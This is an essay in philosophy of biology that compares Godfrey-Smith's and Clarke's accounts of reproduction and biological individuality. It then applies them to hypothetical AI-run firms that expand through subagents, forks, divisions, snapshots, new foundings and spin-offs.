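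Integration is the degree to which the parts depend on one another and divide the work. It is the most obvious difference between a bee colony and a shoal of fish. Godfrey-Smith says less about why it matters, and includes it because it does not always accompany reproductive specialisation. Some sea anemones, for example, form mats in which certain members breed and others fight neighbouring colonies, yet each anemone interacts only with those close to it. Integration also matters because parts that cannot manage without one another tend to succeed or fail together, so differences in success arise mainly between wholes.

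Godfrey-Smith scores each mark as low, intermediate or high. The table describes how his examples compare.

| Case | Bottleneck | Reproductive specialisation | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | One cell | High | High |
| Oak grown from an acorn | One cell | Much less than in humans | High |
| *Volvox carteri*, a green alga that forms swimming colonies | One cell | High: some cells swim, others reproduce | Intermediate |
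| Aspen trunk grown from a root | Partial | Like the oak's | Like the oak's |
| Slime mould | None: separate cells gather | Some | Fairly tight, but temporary |
| Buffalo herd | None | None | Low |

Slime mould cells live alone in the soil while food is plentiful. When food runs short, up to hundreds of thousands of them join to form a slug, which crawls to a suitable place and turns into an upright stalk that scatters some of the cells as spores. The collective therefore begins with many cells, which is nearly the opposite of a bottleneck.

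Humans score high on every mark and herds score low on every mark, so we can say that humans reproduce as wholes without saying the same of herds. But the marks do not rank every case. An aspen trunk has a narrower beginning than a slime mould, but the slime mould may have the clearer division between cells that reproduce and cells that do not. *Volvox* is more specialised than an oak but less integrated. Godfrey-Smith gives no rule for trading one mark against another and sets no score at which growth turns into reproduction. Kim Sterelny, a philosopher who reviewed the 2009 book alongside Godfrey-Smith's replies, counts this as an advantage because nobody has to argue about whether a wolf pack passes some threshold. A pack lineage might even move from a doubtful case to a clear one over time. But someone who has to report a number of offspring gets only a description of each case and still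 has to decide what to count.

### Splitting in two and changing shape

Godfrey-Smith regards fission as a clear case of reproduction, although the word suggests a parent that survives beside its offspring and many cells divide into halves with equal claims to be the original. Natural selection needs lines of descent that differ in how many descendants they leave, and dividing cells provide these whether or not the old cell survives as either half.

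He notes that two other biologists, John Maynard Smith and Stephen Jay Gould, preferred the words "multiplication" and "plurification" respectively. Both words make it explicit that one thing can lead to several. Metamorphosis shows why that matters. A caterpillar can become at most one moth, so the change doesn't add to the number of insects. It still looks like a bottleneck followed by a fresh start, because the caterpillar may lose most of its cells and builds a very different body from what remains.

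Suppose 100 creatures, 50 green and 50 brown, only ever replace themselves in this way. In each round, 90% of the green ones and 70% of the brown ones survive the change. After ten rounds, about 17 green creatures and one brown one remain. Green has gone from half of the population to more than nine-tenths, so there has been selection of a sort, but the population has shrunk by more than four-fifths. *Individuals* points out that without multiplication, some can do better than others only if the population keeps shrinking. Selection of this kind soon runs out of individuals to select from. A population that multiplies can lose four-fifths of its members in every generation and still have many new variants in the next.

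### Production and recurrence

The everyday idea of reproduction also requires that offspring be of the same kind as their parents. This requirement is hard to apply to ferns. A leafy fern releases spores, and each spore can grow into a small, flat, often heart-shaped plant that feeds itself. This second plant makes eggs and sperm, and a fertilized egg grows into a leafy fern. So a leafy fern looks like its grandchildren but nothing like its immediate offspring. Many jellyfish similarly alternate between a form fixed to the sea floor and a form that swims.

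In *Complex Life Cycles and the Evolutionary Process* (2016), Godfrey-Smith revises his account to deal with such cases by treating reproduction as production combined with recurrence. Production is the causal part, in which earlier individuals make later ones. Recurrence means that a form comes back. In a human family, the two seem to be one thing because parents make children who grow up to be like them. In ferns, every step involves production, but the leafy form recurs only at every second step.

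Either can occur without the other. A bird produces a nest, but the nest does not lead to more birds or more nests. Conversely, hearts recur in every generation of mammals, and a child's heart may closely resemble its mother's, but the mother's heart did not make it. The child's heart developed as part of the child, whom the parents produced. Similarly, cells make new copies of most enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions, from genes and not from the old copies. A biologist who knew only that a mother and child had very similar hearts might wrongly conclude that hearts reproduce.

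In the revised account, Godfrey-Smith also compares life cycles by the steps at which multiplication, bottlenecks and sex occur, instead of asking whether a cycle has a bottleneck. The fern's cycle narrows to a single cell twice, at the spore and at the fertilised egg, but has sex only once. Much of the multiplication happens at the spore stage, because one leafy fern sheds a great many spores. Under the earlier account, taken literally, each narrowing begins a new individual, so the two plants are parent and offspring despite their differences. The revised account lets us describe the whole cycle without first deciding which steps count as births.

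### Parents that contribute no material

The philosopher Jim Griesemer has proposed a stricter test. Offspring must be made from parts of their parents, a condition he calls material overlap, and must then develop the ability to reproduce. A bacterium passes this test because each daughter cell consists of material from the mother. So does an aspen, whose new trunks grow out of old roots. The test appeals to anyone troubled by hearts and enzymes because it requires a physical link between generations, not just a likeness.

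Godfrey-Smith answers with retroviruses, the group that includes HIV. A retrovirus carries its genes as RNA, a molecule similar to DNA. After it infects a cell, it copies its RNA sequence into the cell's DNA. The cell later transcribes that DNA back into RNA and makes the proteins for new virus coats. Apart from accidental recycling, all the material in the new particle comes from the infected cell and none from the old particle. Yet the new virus resembles the old one, small variations pass from one to the next, and HIV evolves readily. Godfrey-Smith calls this formal reproduction because the parent determines the form of its offspring without contributing matter.

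He grants that material overlap is common and that formal reproduction depends on other things, such as cells, that reproduce in the ordinary way. But these points don't justify requiring overlap. Griesemer could reserve the word "reproduction" for cases with overlap, but then we would have to say that HIV evolves by natural selection without reproducing. The concept is meant to identify what selection needs, so it seems better to drop the requirement. Requiring development raises a similar problem, because a virus particle hardly develops at all.

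Reproduction still requires a strong enough connection between parent and offspring. A prion is a misfolded protein that makes other proteins of the same type misfold in the same way. It gives the second protein its shape, but doesn't create it or determine its chemical composition. Godfrey-Smith very much doubts that this is reproduction, because the prion has changed something that already existed. The boundary between reproduction and transformation can therefore be gradual, like the boundary between reproduction and growth.

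The philosopher Daniel Dennett tested how far Godfrey-Smith would take the point with the example of a couple, Herb and Alice, who have their genomes sequenced. A computer mixes the two sequences as sexual reproduction would, and a laboratory builds DNA to match the result and puts it into a human egg, which grows into a child, Hal. No molecule of Herb's or Alice's DNA goes into Hal. Godfrey-Smith accepts that Hal is their child and adds that whoever supplied the egg is a parent too. His test is whether structure in the parents causes similar structure in the child, however indirectly.

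### Borrowed machinery and borrowed partners

Retroviruses are scaffolded reproducers, and the evolutionary biologist David Queller doubted whether that category marks anything important. Cowbirds lay their eggs in the nests of other species, which then raise the chicks. Fig trees and fig wasps cannot reproduce without each other. Even males, Queller observed, rely heavily on the cellular machinery that females put into eggs, and nobody thinks this makes males second-rate participants in evolution. He concluded that needing outside help to reproduce does not separate things that evolve by natural selection from things that do not.

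Godfrey-Smith replied that he had never said it did. HIV needs a host cell for every step of its reproduction, yet it is a model case of something that evolves. The category is meant to pick out a kind of fragility, since a scaffolded reproducer can multiply only where its scaffolding exists. This settles most of the dispute, because if we know that something is scaffolded, we know what would stop it from reproducing but not how strongly selection acts on it. For example, a drug that blocks a virus from using its host's cells can end a line of descent without destroying any virus particles.

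Maureen O'Malley, another philosopher of biology, has challenged the use of bottlenecks and germ lines as general marks of reproduction. As its subtitle indicates, her paper *Reproduction Expanded: Multigenerational and Multilineal Units of Evolution* concerns units that extend over several generations or combine several lines of descent.

Lichens show the difficulty with combined lines. A lichen is a close association between a fungus and green algae or photosynthetic bacteria. Some lichens shed small packets containing cells of both partners, and a packet can grow into a new lichen, which clearly has a parent. But the packet cannot narrow to a single cell, since it needs at least one cell of each partner, and no single germ line could serve both. Ferns show the difficulty with generations. They divide reproductive labour between two successive plants, one that makes spores and one that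 makes eggs and sperm, rather than between the cells of one body.

Godfrey-Smith has a partial reply. He never required a one-celled bottleneck, and a packet of a few cells is a narrow beginning for a lichen. He also designed his later account for cycles like the fern's. But the lichen would still score lower than an animal, and it is not obvious that it reproduces any less clearly. The objection seems right that the marks were worked out with animals as the standard, and that a low score may show only that something is built differently from an animal.

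Some partnerships do fail to reproduce, for a different reason. Certain acacia trees grow hollow structures that house ants, and the ants guard the tree. The trees and the ant colonies each reproduce, but the ants in a young acacia need not descend from those that lived in its parent. One colony may drive out another, and in some cases several species share a tree. New partnerships form without being produced by earlier ones, so in this respect the partnership resembles a heart. The bobtail squid, which glows with the help of bacteria, also acquires its partners anew each generation, picking up some six to twelve cells from the seawater when young.

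One ant species studied in Kenya prunes nearly all of its tree's buds except those near its own nesting sites, which in effect sterilises the tree. The ants lose little by this because they and the tree do not reproduce jointly, so their descendants will not depend on the tree's descendants. Godfrey-Smith suggests that tree and ants would start to have offspring together if ants began to find and protect the seedlings of their own tree, and an offshoot of the colony moved into each one as it grew. He would expect this combination to produce more complex adaptations than the present arrangement does.

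### Clarke's two jobs

Clarke offers a more general alternative. She counts at least fifteen definitions of a biological individual, including ones based on sex, bottlenecks, germ lines, physical boundaries and immune responses. In *The Multiple Realizability of Biological Individuals* (2013), she argues that many of these definitions identify a mechanism when they should identify what it does. The eyes of insects, molluscs and owls differ greatly in structure, but they are all eyes because they do the same job. She thinks being an individual similarly depends on two jobs, which different organisms do in different ways.

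Clarke calls the first job policing, which means reducing the capacity of an object's parts to undergo selection against one another. Bottlenecks do this by making the parts alike, and germ lines do it by preventing most parts from contributing to the next generation. But programmed cell death also does it by removing mutant cells, and honey bee workers do it by preventing one another from breeding.

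The other job is demarcation, which means maintaining or increasing the capacity of whole objects to undergo selection against other wholes. Sex can do this by making offspring differ from one another, and boundaries can do it by stopping parts from moving between wholes. One of Clarke's examples is *Botryllus schlosseri*, a sea squirt that spreads over rocks in colonies. When two colonies meet, they may join their blood vessels and fuse, or an immune reaction may destroy the connecting vessels and leave a wall of scar tissue between them. Biologists think the reaction protects a colony from fusing with one that would take more than its share of the joint offspring.

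For Clarke, an individual is anything that has both sorts of mechanism. Policing alone is not enough. The parts of a human muscle cell work together with hardly any conflict, but nobody studying human evolution needs to count muscle cells, because the body has suppressed their ability to compete as units. Gaia, the whole Earth considered as one organism, would face a related problem even if its parts were well policed, because there is no population of Earths for selection to act on.

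Clarke's individuals also come in degrees, and she needs this to avoid circularity. A germ line is too complex to have arisen by chance, so selection among whole bodies presumably shaped it. But if bodies needed germ lines before selection could act on them, germ lines could never have evolved. Clarke starts instead with free-living cells. A mutation makes one of them slightly sticky, and its descendants form clumps. Stickiness is a very weak individuating mechanism, and it arose without selection among clumps. The clumps differ slightly from one another, so selection among them can now begin, and it may favour clumps with better ways of holding together.

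Clarke's work on plants complicates the case for policing. In *Plant Individuality and Multilevel Selection Theory*, she argues that competition among a plant's parts need not harm the plant and can even help it. If a mutation that benefits a branch also benefits the tree, competition among branches can weed out harmful mutations and spread useful ones within the tree's lifetime. The support comes mainly from mathematical models, and in 2012 Clarke acknowledged that there was little direct evidence of such selection in plants. If it does occur, a tree can be an individual even though its branches are also individuals to some degree, and completely suppressing the parts is neither necessary nor always desirable.

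Clarke identifies the level at which to count individuals but says little about when one ends and the next begins, and she states that tracking an individual through time is not her aim. She requires only some tendency to multiply, and suggests that growing and then breaking up at a certain size would be enough. Godfrey-Smith's bottleneck directly addresses when a new individual begins, so the two accounts can be used together in many cases, though they do not always agree.

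### One aspen clone, two verdicts

The two philosophers' criteria lead to different answers in the following comparison, though neither works through it. Two aspen clones could send up new trunks from their roots in exactly the same way but share resources differently. In one, water and sugar flow through the roots from trunks with plenty to trunks in need, while in the other, the strongest trunks draw resources from the weakest. Clarke calls the first kind of sharing egalitarian and the second capitalistic, and real plants show both. In one species of goldenrod, sister plants compete for nutrients from their parent, and the larger ones do better.

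Clarke treats this difference as decisive. In the egalitarian clone, a trunk with a useful mutation can hardly outdo its neighbours because the roots even out the results. Selection among trunks is therefore weak, which makes the connected group a better candidate for the individual and a new trunk closer to growth. In the capitalistic clone, small advantages become large ones, so selection among trunks is stronger and a new trunk is closer to an offspring.

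Godfrey-Smith's marks would put a new trunk in either clone at much the same point between growth and reproduction. New trunks in both clones start from the same number of cells, so each has the same partial fresh start. Reproductive specialisation is also the same in both. Integration may not differ either, because trunks that compete for a common supply may depend on it as heavily as trunks that share it evenly.

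The results of these tests can also diverge over time. If a burrowing animal cuts the root between two trunks, the exchange between them stops, and on Clarke's view they may become more separate as individuals. The bottleneck test gives the same result as before, because it depends on how a trunk began.

Godfrey-Smith and Clarke would also disagree about an oak. Godfrey-Smith ranks it below a human on reproductive specialisation because it doesn't set aside a germ line. Clarke asks whether anything else limits selection among the oak's parts. A shared trunk might, since no branch can flourish for long if the trunk fails. If such mechanisms worked as well as a germ line, the oak would be as much an individual as a pig. Nobody has shown that they do, so the disagreement is still about what would count as evidence.

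Clarke and Godfrey-Smith conflict most sharply over trunks that belong to different clones. Aspen roots often fuse underground, and Clarke cites a study of one site where grafts between clones were as common as grafts within them. If a group of trunks from two clones shares resources so evenly that none can outdo the rest, the group could count as an individual to some degree under Clarke's approach, provided that such groups also differ in ways they can pass on. For Godfrey-Smith, the group has a more basic defect, because it had no common beginning and no earlier group produced it. Unless it can found further groups of the same kind, it is like the acacia and its ants, a combination that may recur but does not reproduce.

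## Five ways an AI-run firm can expand, and what each counts as

An AI-run firm can expand by adding short-lived instances, building lasting divisions, copying itself whole, founding a second firm from a small package of instructions and money, or spinning off a division. The verdicts below extend Godfrey-Smith's and Clarke's tests to such firms, which neither of them discusses.

Strictly, a firm made of instances is not a collective reproducer. *Individuals* defines a collective reproducer as made of simple reproducers, or of smaller collectives made of them, and Godfrey-Smith doubts that the three marks help with anything else. An instance is not a simple reproducer because it can't run a second instance without computers and software outside itself, which makes it more like a virus than a bacterium. The marks are still usable because they describe features of the whole, which a firm has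 whatever its parts are like: how narrowly it began, which of its parts can found new wholes, and how far the parts depend on one another.

A group of instances that depends heavily on the old firm is probably part of it, while a group whose members depend mainly on one another is a better candidate for a new firm. The integration scores below therefore measure ties within the new group, and ties to the old firm count as evidence of growth.

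### Hundreds of short-lived instances

Suppose an AI-run insurance firm has 100 instances when a storm causes a sudden increase in claims. Its lead agent launches 300 more for the afternoon. They spend from one budget, read and write one memory, and stop when the claims run out.

Current software works roughly like this on a smaller scale. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, part of the documentation for its programming agent Claude Code, describes helper instances that take side tasks from a main conversation. Each helper normally starts with a fresh context, receives a written description of its task and returns a summary of its work. By default, a session cannot start another helper while 20 are running, but there is no limit on the total number it can start. Helpers can start other helpers, down to three layers below the main conversation. According to Anthropic's *Multiagent sessions*,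 agents working together on the company's platform for hosted agents share files and credentials, but each keeps its own conversation history.

The firm now runs more instances, but it is still one firm. Each of the 300 instances begins from a short message, but the group never passes through a narrow stage from which a new firm could develop. Reproductive specialisation can be high, because an owner can withhold the tool for starting helpers from instances that don't need it. The instances depend on the firm for money, tasks and memory, and hardly at all on one another.

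Little passes from one instance to the next, because they all share one memory and each loses its context when it stops. The storm has made the firm grow, as an oak grows when it puts out leaves. The added instances stop that evening.

### Launched instances and forks

The instances have not reproduced either, although the lead agent caused the helpers to exist and they closely resemble it. Most of the resemblance comes from the stored weights that the lead and its helpers all run from, and a helper would have had the same abilities if a person or a timer had launched it. Hearts likewise recur in each generation of mammals without one heart serving as the template for the next. Enzymes are a closer comparison, because a cell makes each new enzyme from a stored gene.

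The lead may learn over a week that one repair company always leaves scaffolding out of its quotes. A new helper will know this only if the lead puts it in the task message or in notes the helper can read. Anthropic says a new helper does not see the main conversation, the files the main agent has read or its automatic memory, though most helpers do load the project's standing instructions. Godfrey-Smith accepted Hal as the child of Herb and Alice because structure in the parents caused similar structure in the child. By that standard, the lead is its helper's parent only with respect to the few sentences it wrote.

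A fork has a parent instance. In Claude Code, it starts with the same instructions, tools, model and message history as the conversation it came from, so it has information about the scaffolding. If that conversation had gone differently, the fork would have differed accordingly. A fork is also cheaper to run than a fresh helper when the task needs the same background, because it can reuse earlier processing of the shared text.

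Evolution among these forks would not get far, however, because a Claude Code fork cannot start further forks, and only its final result goes back to the parent conversation. An unusually productive conversation might have ten forks, but those forks would have no descendants in which small differences could build up. This is a limit in one company's software in 2026, and another developer could remove it. Users can already copy a whole session into a new background session. Resuming a finished helper is different, because the helper keeps its full history and continues as the same instance.

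When a firm launches its instances, the more likely population is a set of files. In Claude Code, a short text file defines each kind of custom helper, and an edit to the file usually takes effect within seconds. The edit applies to every later helper of that kind, but what one helper learns may not reach any others. If a firm keeps several versions of the file, copies the ones that work best and alters the copies, the files vary, multiply and pass on their differences, which makes them scaffolded reproducers, like genes. Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration* describes an even less direct link between instances, in which an agent writes a program that runs many agents and combines their results.

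### Divisions that keep their own memory

The insurer might instead set up permanent divisions for motor, home and travel claims. Each division keeps its own notes and starts its own instances, which read those notes before doing anything else. When the firm enters a new line of business, an existing division supplies three instances and a selection of its notes.

The components for this exist. A Claude Code helper can have a memory directory that persists across conversations, and each new instance of that helper starts with the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main notes file, whichever is shorter. Anthropic also offers agent teams, in which a lead agent assigns work to teammates that have separate contexts and message each other directly. A firm would still have to decide which notes a new division receives.

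Divisions can inherit differences through these notes even if they all use the same weights. Clarke gives a biological parallel in *The Multiple Realizability of Biological Individuals*. Aphids in a clone carry different strains of the bacterium *Buchnera*, the strain affects an aphid's chances of reproducing, and mothers pass their strain on. Selection can therefore act within a clone on differences that are not in the aphids' own genes. Likewise, a travel division has a heritable difference if it has learned to spot forged hotel receipts and all its new instances read notes on how to do so.

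A new division starts from three instances and some notes, which is a partial bottleneck, like an aspen trunk sprouting from a root. The starting group is much smaller than a division, but its instances may disagree with one another, and the new division can inherit the disagreement. Specialisation is low because any division can help to start another. Integration is intermediate because each division has its own staff and methods but uses the firm's bank account, licence and name. Divisions multiply and pass on differences, but the number of firms stays at one.

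So the firm has grown, and a population has been reproducing inside it. Both descriptions are correct, as botanists found when they counted eelgrass genets and ramets together. How much the inner population matters depends partly on how headquarters divides computing power. If profitable divisions get more, a small advantage grows, as it does in the aspen clones that Clarke calls capitalistic. If all divisions get the same amount, a better one can't expand at the expense of the others.

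This could become the usual way for AI-run firms to expand. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel asks why a company would pay another firm's markup when it could run copies of the same workers itself. Patel doubts that one giant firm would take over everything, because internal planning still needs market profits and losses to correct it. But if firms become few and very large, much of any selection that occurs may be among their divisions.

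### Central updates as a curb on selection

Headquarters can also stop the divisions from evolving by overwriting what they have learned. Suppose one instance in a hundred has picked up a shortcut, new instances inherit it through their notes, and the group that uses it grows faster than the group that doesn't, so the ratio of users to non-users rises 10% a day. After 30 days about 15% of instances use the shortcut, and after 60 days about 75% do. If headquarters replaces everyone's notes with a standard set every seven days, the shortcut reaches only about 2% of instances before it is erased and has to arise again.

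In Clarke's terms, this overwriting is policing. She lists several ways to limit selection inside a collection: reduce the differences among its members, stop those differences from affecting success, or stop members from passing them on. Overwriting removes the differences and prevents members from passing them on. By her test, the instances and divisions then become weaker candidates for being the individual, and the firm becomes a stronger one. An update makes less difference to Godfrey-Smith's marks, because it changes neither how a division began nor which parts can found others, though it may bind the divisions more closely together.

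Firms can buy software for this purpose. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a scheduled process called dreaming, which reviews agents' sessions and memories, looks for patterns and revises the memories. Owners can apply the changes automatically or check them first. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, many agents can share one memory store, owners can make it read-only for some of them, and developers can restore earlier versions of a memory. Agents have much less chance to diverge when they share a read-only store than when each writes to its own.

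Besides erasing, dreaming may take a method that one instance has found, such as a good way to detect forged receipts, and give it to all the others. It is more natural to describe this as the firm learning than as selection among instances, because a central process picks out the method. The method can spread even if the instance that found it stops within the hour and leaves no successors. The central AI in Patel's essay, which takes back what its specialised copies have learned, would have the same effect.

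Clarke's test requires heritable differences between firms as well as policing. Updates made within a single firm don't reduce those differences. But if a developer sent the same revised memory to every insurer on its platform, the update would reduce differences among firms as well as within them, which would weaken the case for counting the firm as the individual.

The case is more complicated when a supplier owns the updating software. Clarke leaves open whether an individual must contain the mechanisms that make it an individual, but she suggests that mechanisms in the environment might be enough if they are stable and their effects are heritable. An insurer that rents its updating service could qualify as an individual on that view, provided that any firm it founds can rent the service too.

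### A second firm from a full snapshot

Suppose the owner copies everything in the insurer that a computer can copy: weights, notes, instruction files and the current context of every instance. The owner then runs the copy on other machines, with a new name and a new bank account. Part of this is already possible, since Anthropic's customers can export memories as files. The copy doesn't include the lease, the customers' contracts or the money, so the second insurer starts with years of memories but perhaps no customers.

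The founding has no bottleneck, because a firm of 400 instances produces another firm of 400 that was never small. A buffalo herd that splits also lacks a bottleneck, yet the snapshot seems a much clearer case of a new individual. When a herd splits, the existing buffalo move into two groups, and neither is a copy of the whole. A snapshot copies every part in its place, along with the connections among the parts. Within a week the two insurers have different customers and debts, and either can fail while the other carries on.

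The right comparison is fission, which Godfrey-Smith accepts as reproduction even when neither half has a better claim to be the original. A new individual therefore does not always need a narrow beginning. In collectives, a narrow beginning is evidence of reproduction, but its absence here matters less than the fact that there are now two separate, highly integrated organisations, one of which came from the other.

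The lack of a bottleneck still affects how the firms would evolve. Suppose one of the insurer's ten divisions has stopped checking invoices twice. A snapshot of the firm includes one careless division and nine careful ones, and so will a snapshot of that copy. Botanists call Pinot meunier a chimera, an individual that combines genetically different cells from the beginning. Godfrey-Smith points out that calling it a chimera, in the strict sense, treats each vine as a new individual rather than part of one large, patchy clone. The second insurer also starts out mixed, and any competition among its divisions continues.

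Such competition can make parent and offspring differ even when the copying is perfect. Clarke imagines an aphid clone in which every insect carries the same version of a gene at the start of summer. By the end of summer, selection among the insects has left 80% of them carrying a mutant version. Next summer's clones come from this population, so they may not resemble the original clone. Likewise, an insurer copied in December passes on its divisions as they are then, even if it succeeded because of how they worked in March.

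Restoring a snapshot produces a second firm only if both versions run and they separate. If a fire destroys the insurer's computers and the owner starts the stored copy in their place, the same firm continues. If both versions run but merge their memories every night and spend from one account, the owner has built a larger insurer with two sets of computers.

### A second firm from weights, policy and capital

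A founder can also take very little from the old firm. Suppose the insurer's lead agent writes six pages on how to set prices, which claims to investigate and why to check every invoice twice. An investor puts in $100,000. One new instance of the same model reads the pages and starts building an insurer.

Of the five ways to expand, founding a new firm through a lead agent starts from the least material. If the lead agent writes "once" where it meant "twice", every division of the new firm may adopt the lower standard, whereas the same mistake in one division of the old firm would have stayed there. Similarly, a mutation in an acorn reaches more of the tree than a mutation in a twig. The new firm also starts without the old firm's quarrels and outdated notes, but it loses any useful skill that nobody wrote down.

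How narrow the bottleneck is depends much more on how many separately varying parts the new firm starts with than on how much information they contain. A fertilised egg is a narrow bottleneck because it is a single cell, even though it holds a complete set of genes. If the insurer founded the new firm with one fork that remembered ten years of business, the bottleneck would still be narrow, because everything would develop from one instance. Patel imagines a hundred copies of a gifted founder, each with $100 million and a different industry to enter. Each company would start from a narrow bottleneck, however much its founder knew.

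Specialisation is high if one office writes the founding pages and the claims handlers cannot write them. Integration is high once the new firm's divisions rely on one another. The result is one more firm, which inherits whatever differences are recorded in the pages. Of the five cases, this is the clearest example of reproduction.

The old firm supplies hardly any of the material for the new one. The model may belong to a developer, the money comes from an investor, and the founding also depends on outside machinery such as rented computers and a company register. This doesn't rule out reproduction, since retroviruses reproduce even though a new virus particle need not contain any matter from the old one.

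Where the pages came from matters more. If both insurers bought the same six pages from a consultant, the new insurer has no parent firm, and the two are alike because they share a source. The old insurer is a parent only if a change in how it worked would have changed how the new one works.

### Whether a chain of shops is one firm or many

Human businesses have long expanded by copying their outlets. In *Replication as Strategy* (2001), the management scholars Sidney Winter and Gabriel Szulanski counted more than 60 industries with companies that open large numbers of similar outlets, as McDonald's does. These industries include hotels, banking and cleaning services. They argue that such companies do more than exploit a simple formula. A company first explores, creating and refining its business model, and then stabilises the model and copies it on a large scale.

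*Tracking a Moving Arrow Core* (Foss, 2009) uses two terms that help with AI-run firms. The "Arrow core" is the full and correct specification of what is worth copying and of the settings where it would work best. The company actually copies from a "template", which only approximates that specification. A template does the same job as the insurer's six pages, and it may likewise omit something that mattered.

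When head office opens every outlet in a chain from the same template, as central organisations commonly do, the chain is one firm that has grown, even if a different person owns each outlet under a franchise. A new outlet in Leeds has no parent outlet. It resembles the one in York because both come from the template, just as two helpers launched from one file resemble each other. If the manager in Leeds finds a faster way to serve lunch, later outlets will use it only if head office changes the template.

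Outlets can still succeed or fail separately. Winter, Szulanski and colleagues (2012), in *Reproducing Knowledge*, studied inaccurate replication and failure in franchise organisations. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Replicate Success*, they investigated nearly 2,500 outlets of an American franchise that sells photocopying, office supplies and business services. Such a study needs outlets that differ and outlets that close, so it covers variation and survival. For selection to build on itself, successful outlets must also give rise to others like them. That could happen if head office modelled new outlets on its best ones, and the exploration stage may sometimes work that way.

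Chains also show that human firms have found the head office hard to copy. Gwern Branwen remarks that corporations cannot replicate themselves, and this holds even for a chain of identical restaurants, because the chain copies its restaurants and not the head office that opens them. A restaurant cannot open another restaurant. In an AI-run firm, the head office also consists largely of instances, notes and instructions, so an owner can copy it as easily as the rest of the firm. If the outlet in Leeds received its own copy of the head office, it could open further outlets, change the template and pass on the changes, and the chain would then count as a population.

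### A division cut loose

Finally, the insurer's owner might turn the travel division into a separate company. The division had 100 of the firm's 400 instances, so the split leaves one firm with 300 instances and another with 100. This creates a new firm without starting any new instances, unlike the afternoon of the storm, when the insurer added 300 instances but remained one firm.

Many corals and sea anemones produce new colonies or animals when part of an old one breaks away. Godfrey-Smith notes that some of these species have features that suggest they evolved to fragment, while in other cases the break may be an accident. Firms could differ in the same way. When a court breaks up an insurer, the result is two firms, but neither necessarily tends to split again. An insurer might instead require any division that reaches 100 instances to leave, and each departing division might keep the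 rule. That rule would give these firms the simple tendency to multiply that Clarke requires.

Splitting off a division can count as reproduction even if someone outside the division does it. Every Red Delicious apple tree, for example, descends from one tree in Iowa through cuttings that growers took.

The travel company scores low on the bottleneck because it becomes independent with 100 instances and all their notes. The division may have begun years earlier with three instances. On Godfrey-Smith's account, that was its partial fresh start, and the separation doesn't add another. Clarke would give the separation more weight because it ends the shared budget and central updates that had limited selection between the division and the rest of the firm.

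Specialisation and integration depend on what the division takes with it. If headquarters did all the billing and wrote all the founding instructions, the travel company can neither run itself nor found another company until it builds its own offices for that work, and it may fail before then.

The travel company also inherits unevenly from its parent. It keeps all the division's habits, but its parent is the whole insurer, and a company that sells only travel cover may resemble a rival travel insurer more than it resembles its parent. It will still inherit any of the parent's general policies that governed the division. Spinning off a division is therefore reproduction by fragmentation when the division can survive alone, but it is a weaker case of reproduction than founding a firm from policy and capital.

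### The scores for the five cases

The table assumes that the new firms keep separate budgets and memories, that a central office controls the founding of firms, and that the policy pages come from the older firm. Integration means ties within whatever is new.

| Way of expanding | Bottleneck | Reproductive specialisation | Integration | More firms? | Differences passed on? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
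| Short-lived instances with one budget and memory | None for the group | High if only the lead can launch | Low; they depend on the old firm | No | Hardly any between instances | Growth |
| Lasting divisions with their own memory | Partial | Low | Intermediate | No, but more divisions | Yes, unless central updates overwrite them | Growth of the firm, reproduction of divisions |
| Second firm from a full snapshot | None | High, copied from the old firm | High | Yes, if both run | Yes, including mixtures and accidents | Reproduction by fission |
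| Second firm from weights, policy and capital | Narrow | High | High once built | Yes | Yes, where the pages record them | Clearest case of reproduction |
| Division cut loose | None at the separation | Low until it has a founding office | Varies with what it takes along | Yes | The division's own, and some of the firm's | Reproduction by fragmentation, a weaker case |

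## How the choice of unit changes offspring counts and fitness

Counting a firm's expansion as reproduction rather than growth changes its number of offspring, and therefore its estimated fitness. Botanists have faced this problem for decades with plants that spread by sprouting. They can count the seedlings a whole genet produces, count its ramets or growing tips, or weigh it. These measures can rank the same two plants in opposite orders.

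### What botanists count in a clonal plant

Ideally, a botanist would record the genes and traits of every seed in a population, wait one generation, and then record the same facts about the seeds that those seeds went on to produce. Nobody can do this in practice. Wind and water carry seeds in and out of the study area, many seeds lie buried, and some plants outlive any research project. Clarke explains that the most established alternative is a method John Harper founded in 1977. The botanist marks out a plot, counts some convenient part of each genet, such as its trunks, and returns later to count again:

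size at the next visit = size now + births of parts − deaths of parts

An aspen clone with 200 trunks that gains 30 and loses 10 grows to 220. If the whole clone, or genet, is the unit, its size is a proxy for seed production, because its total seeds equal the number of trunks times the average number of seeds per trunk. A new trunk is then a sign that the genet will reproduce well, as healthy heart cells may be in a human, but it is not an offspring.

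Other botanists count the new trunk as an offspring. Clarke reports that in 1992 Fagerström proposed measuring generations from one growing tip to the next rather than from seed to seed. A ramet then has two kinds of offspring, seeds and further ramets, and its fitness is their sum, usually weighted by how closely each is related to the parent. Suppose a trunk leaves two new trunks and four seedlings. If each seedling counts as half because another plant supplied half its genes, the trunk's fitness is 2 + (4 × ½) = 4. Pan and Price also prefer to count units smaller than the genet, and they want a measure that combines the number of clonal offspring with genetic information. Van Valen thought expansion alone could count as fitness, which would make biomass a reasonable measure.

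The disagreement is sharpest over plants that never set seed. Every *Hydrilla verticillata* plant in Florida is female, so the species can't produce seeds there. It spreads by tubers and detached buds, and it has choked waterways throughout the state. A botanist who counts only sexually produced genets must give it a fitness of zero. Those who defend this count reply that hydrilla's success will be temporary, because a plant without sex can't produce new combinations of genes fast enough when conditions change. Clarke notes that each side can find comparative studies in its favour.

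Clarke calls the choice between genets and ramets the "demographer's dilemma". She cites work by Pedersen and Tuomi showing that the two views are not mathematically equivalent under even roughly realistic assumptions, such as that crowding affects growth. Botanists who choose differently will therefore sometimes make different predictions about the same plants.

### Two fitnesses for one firm

Theorists who study selection on groups draw a similar distinction. Bourrat (2015), in *Levels, Time and Fitness in Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, takes it from the biologists Damuth and Heisler and the philosopher Samir Okasha. A group's fitness can be measured by the number of members it produces or by the number of new groups it produces, whatever their size. A wolf pack that grows from five wolves to fifteen without splitting does well on the first measure but scores zero on the second.

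For AI-run firms, the two measures are the number of instances and the number of firms, and they can give very different results. In the hypothetical example, firms A and B each began with 100 instances. A ended as one firm of 800 instances, and B as four firms of 100 each. Counted by instances, A multiplied by 8 and B by 4, so A's share of the total rose from 1/2 to 2/3. Counted by firms, A remained one firm while B became four, so A's share fell from 1/2 to 1/5.

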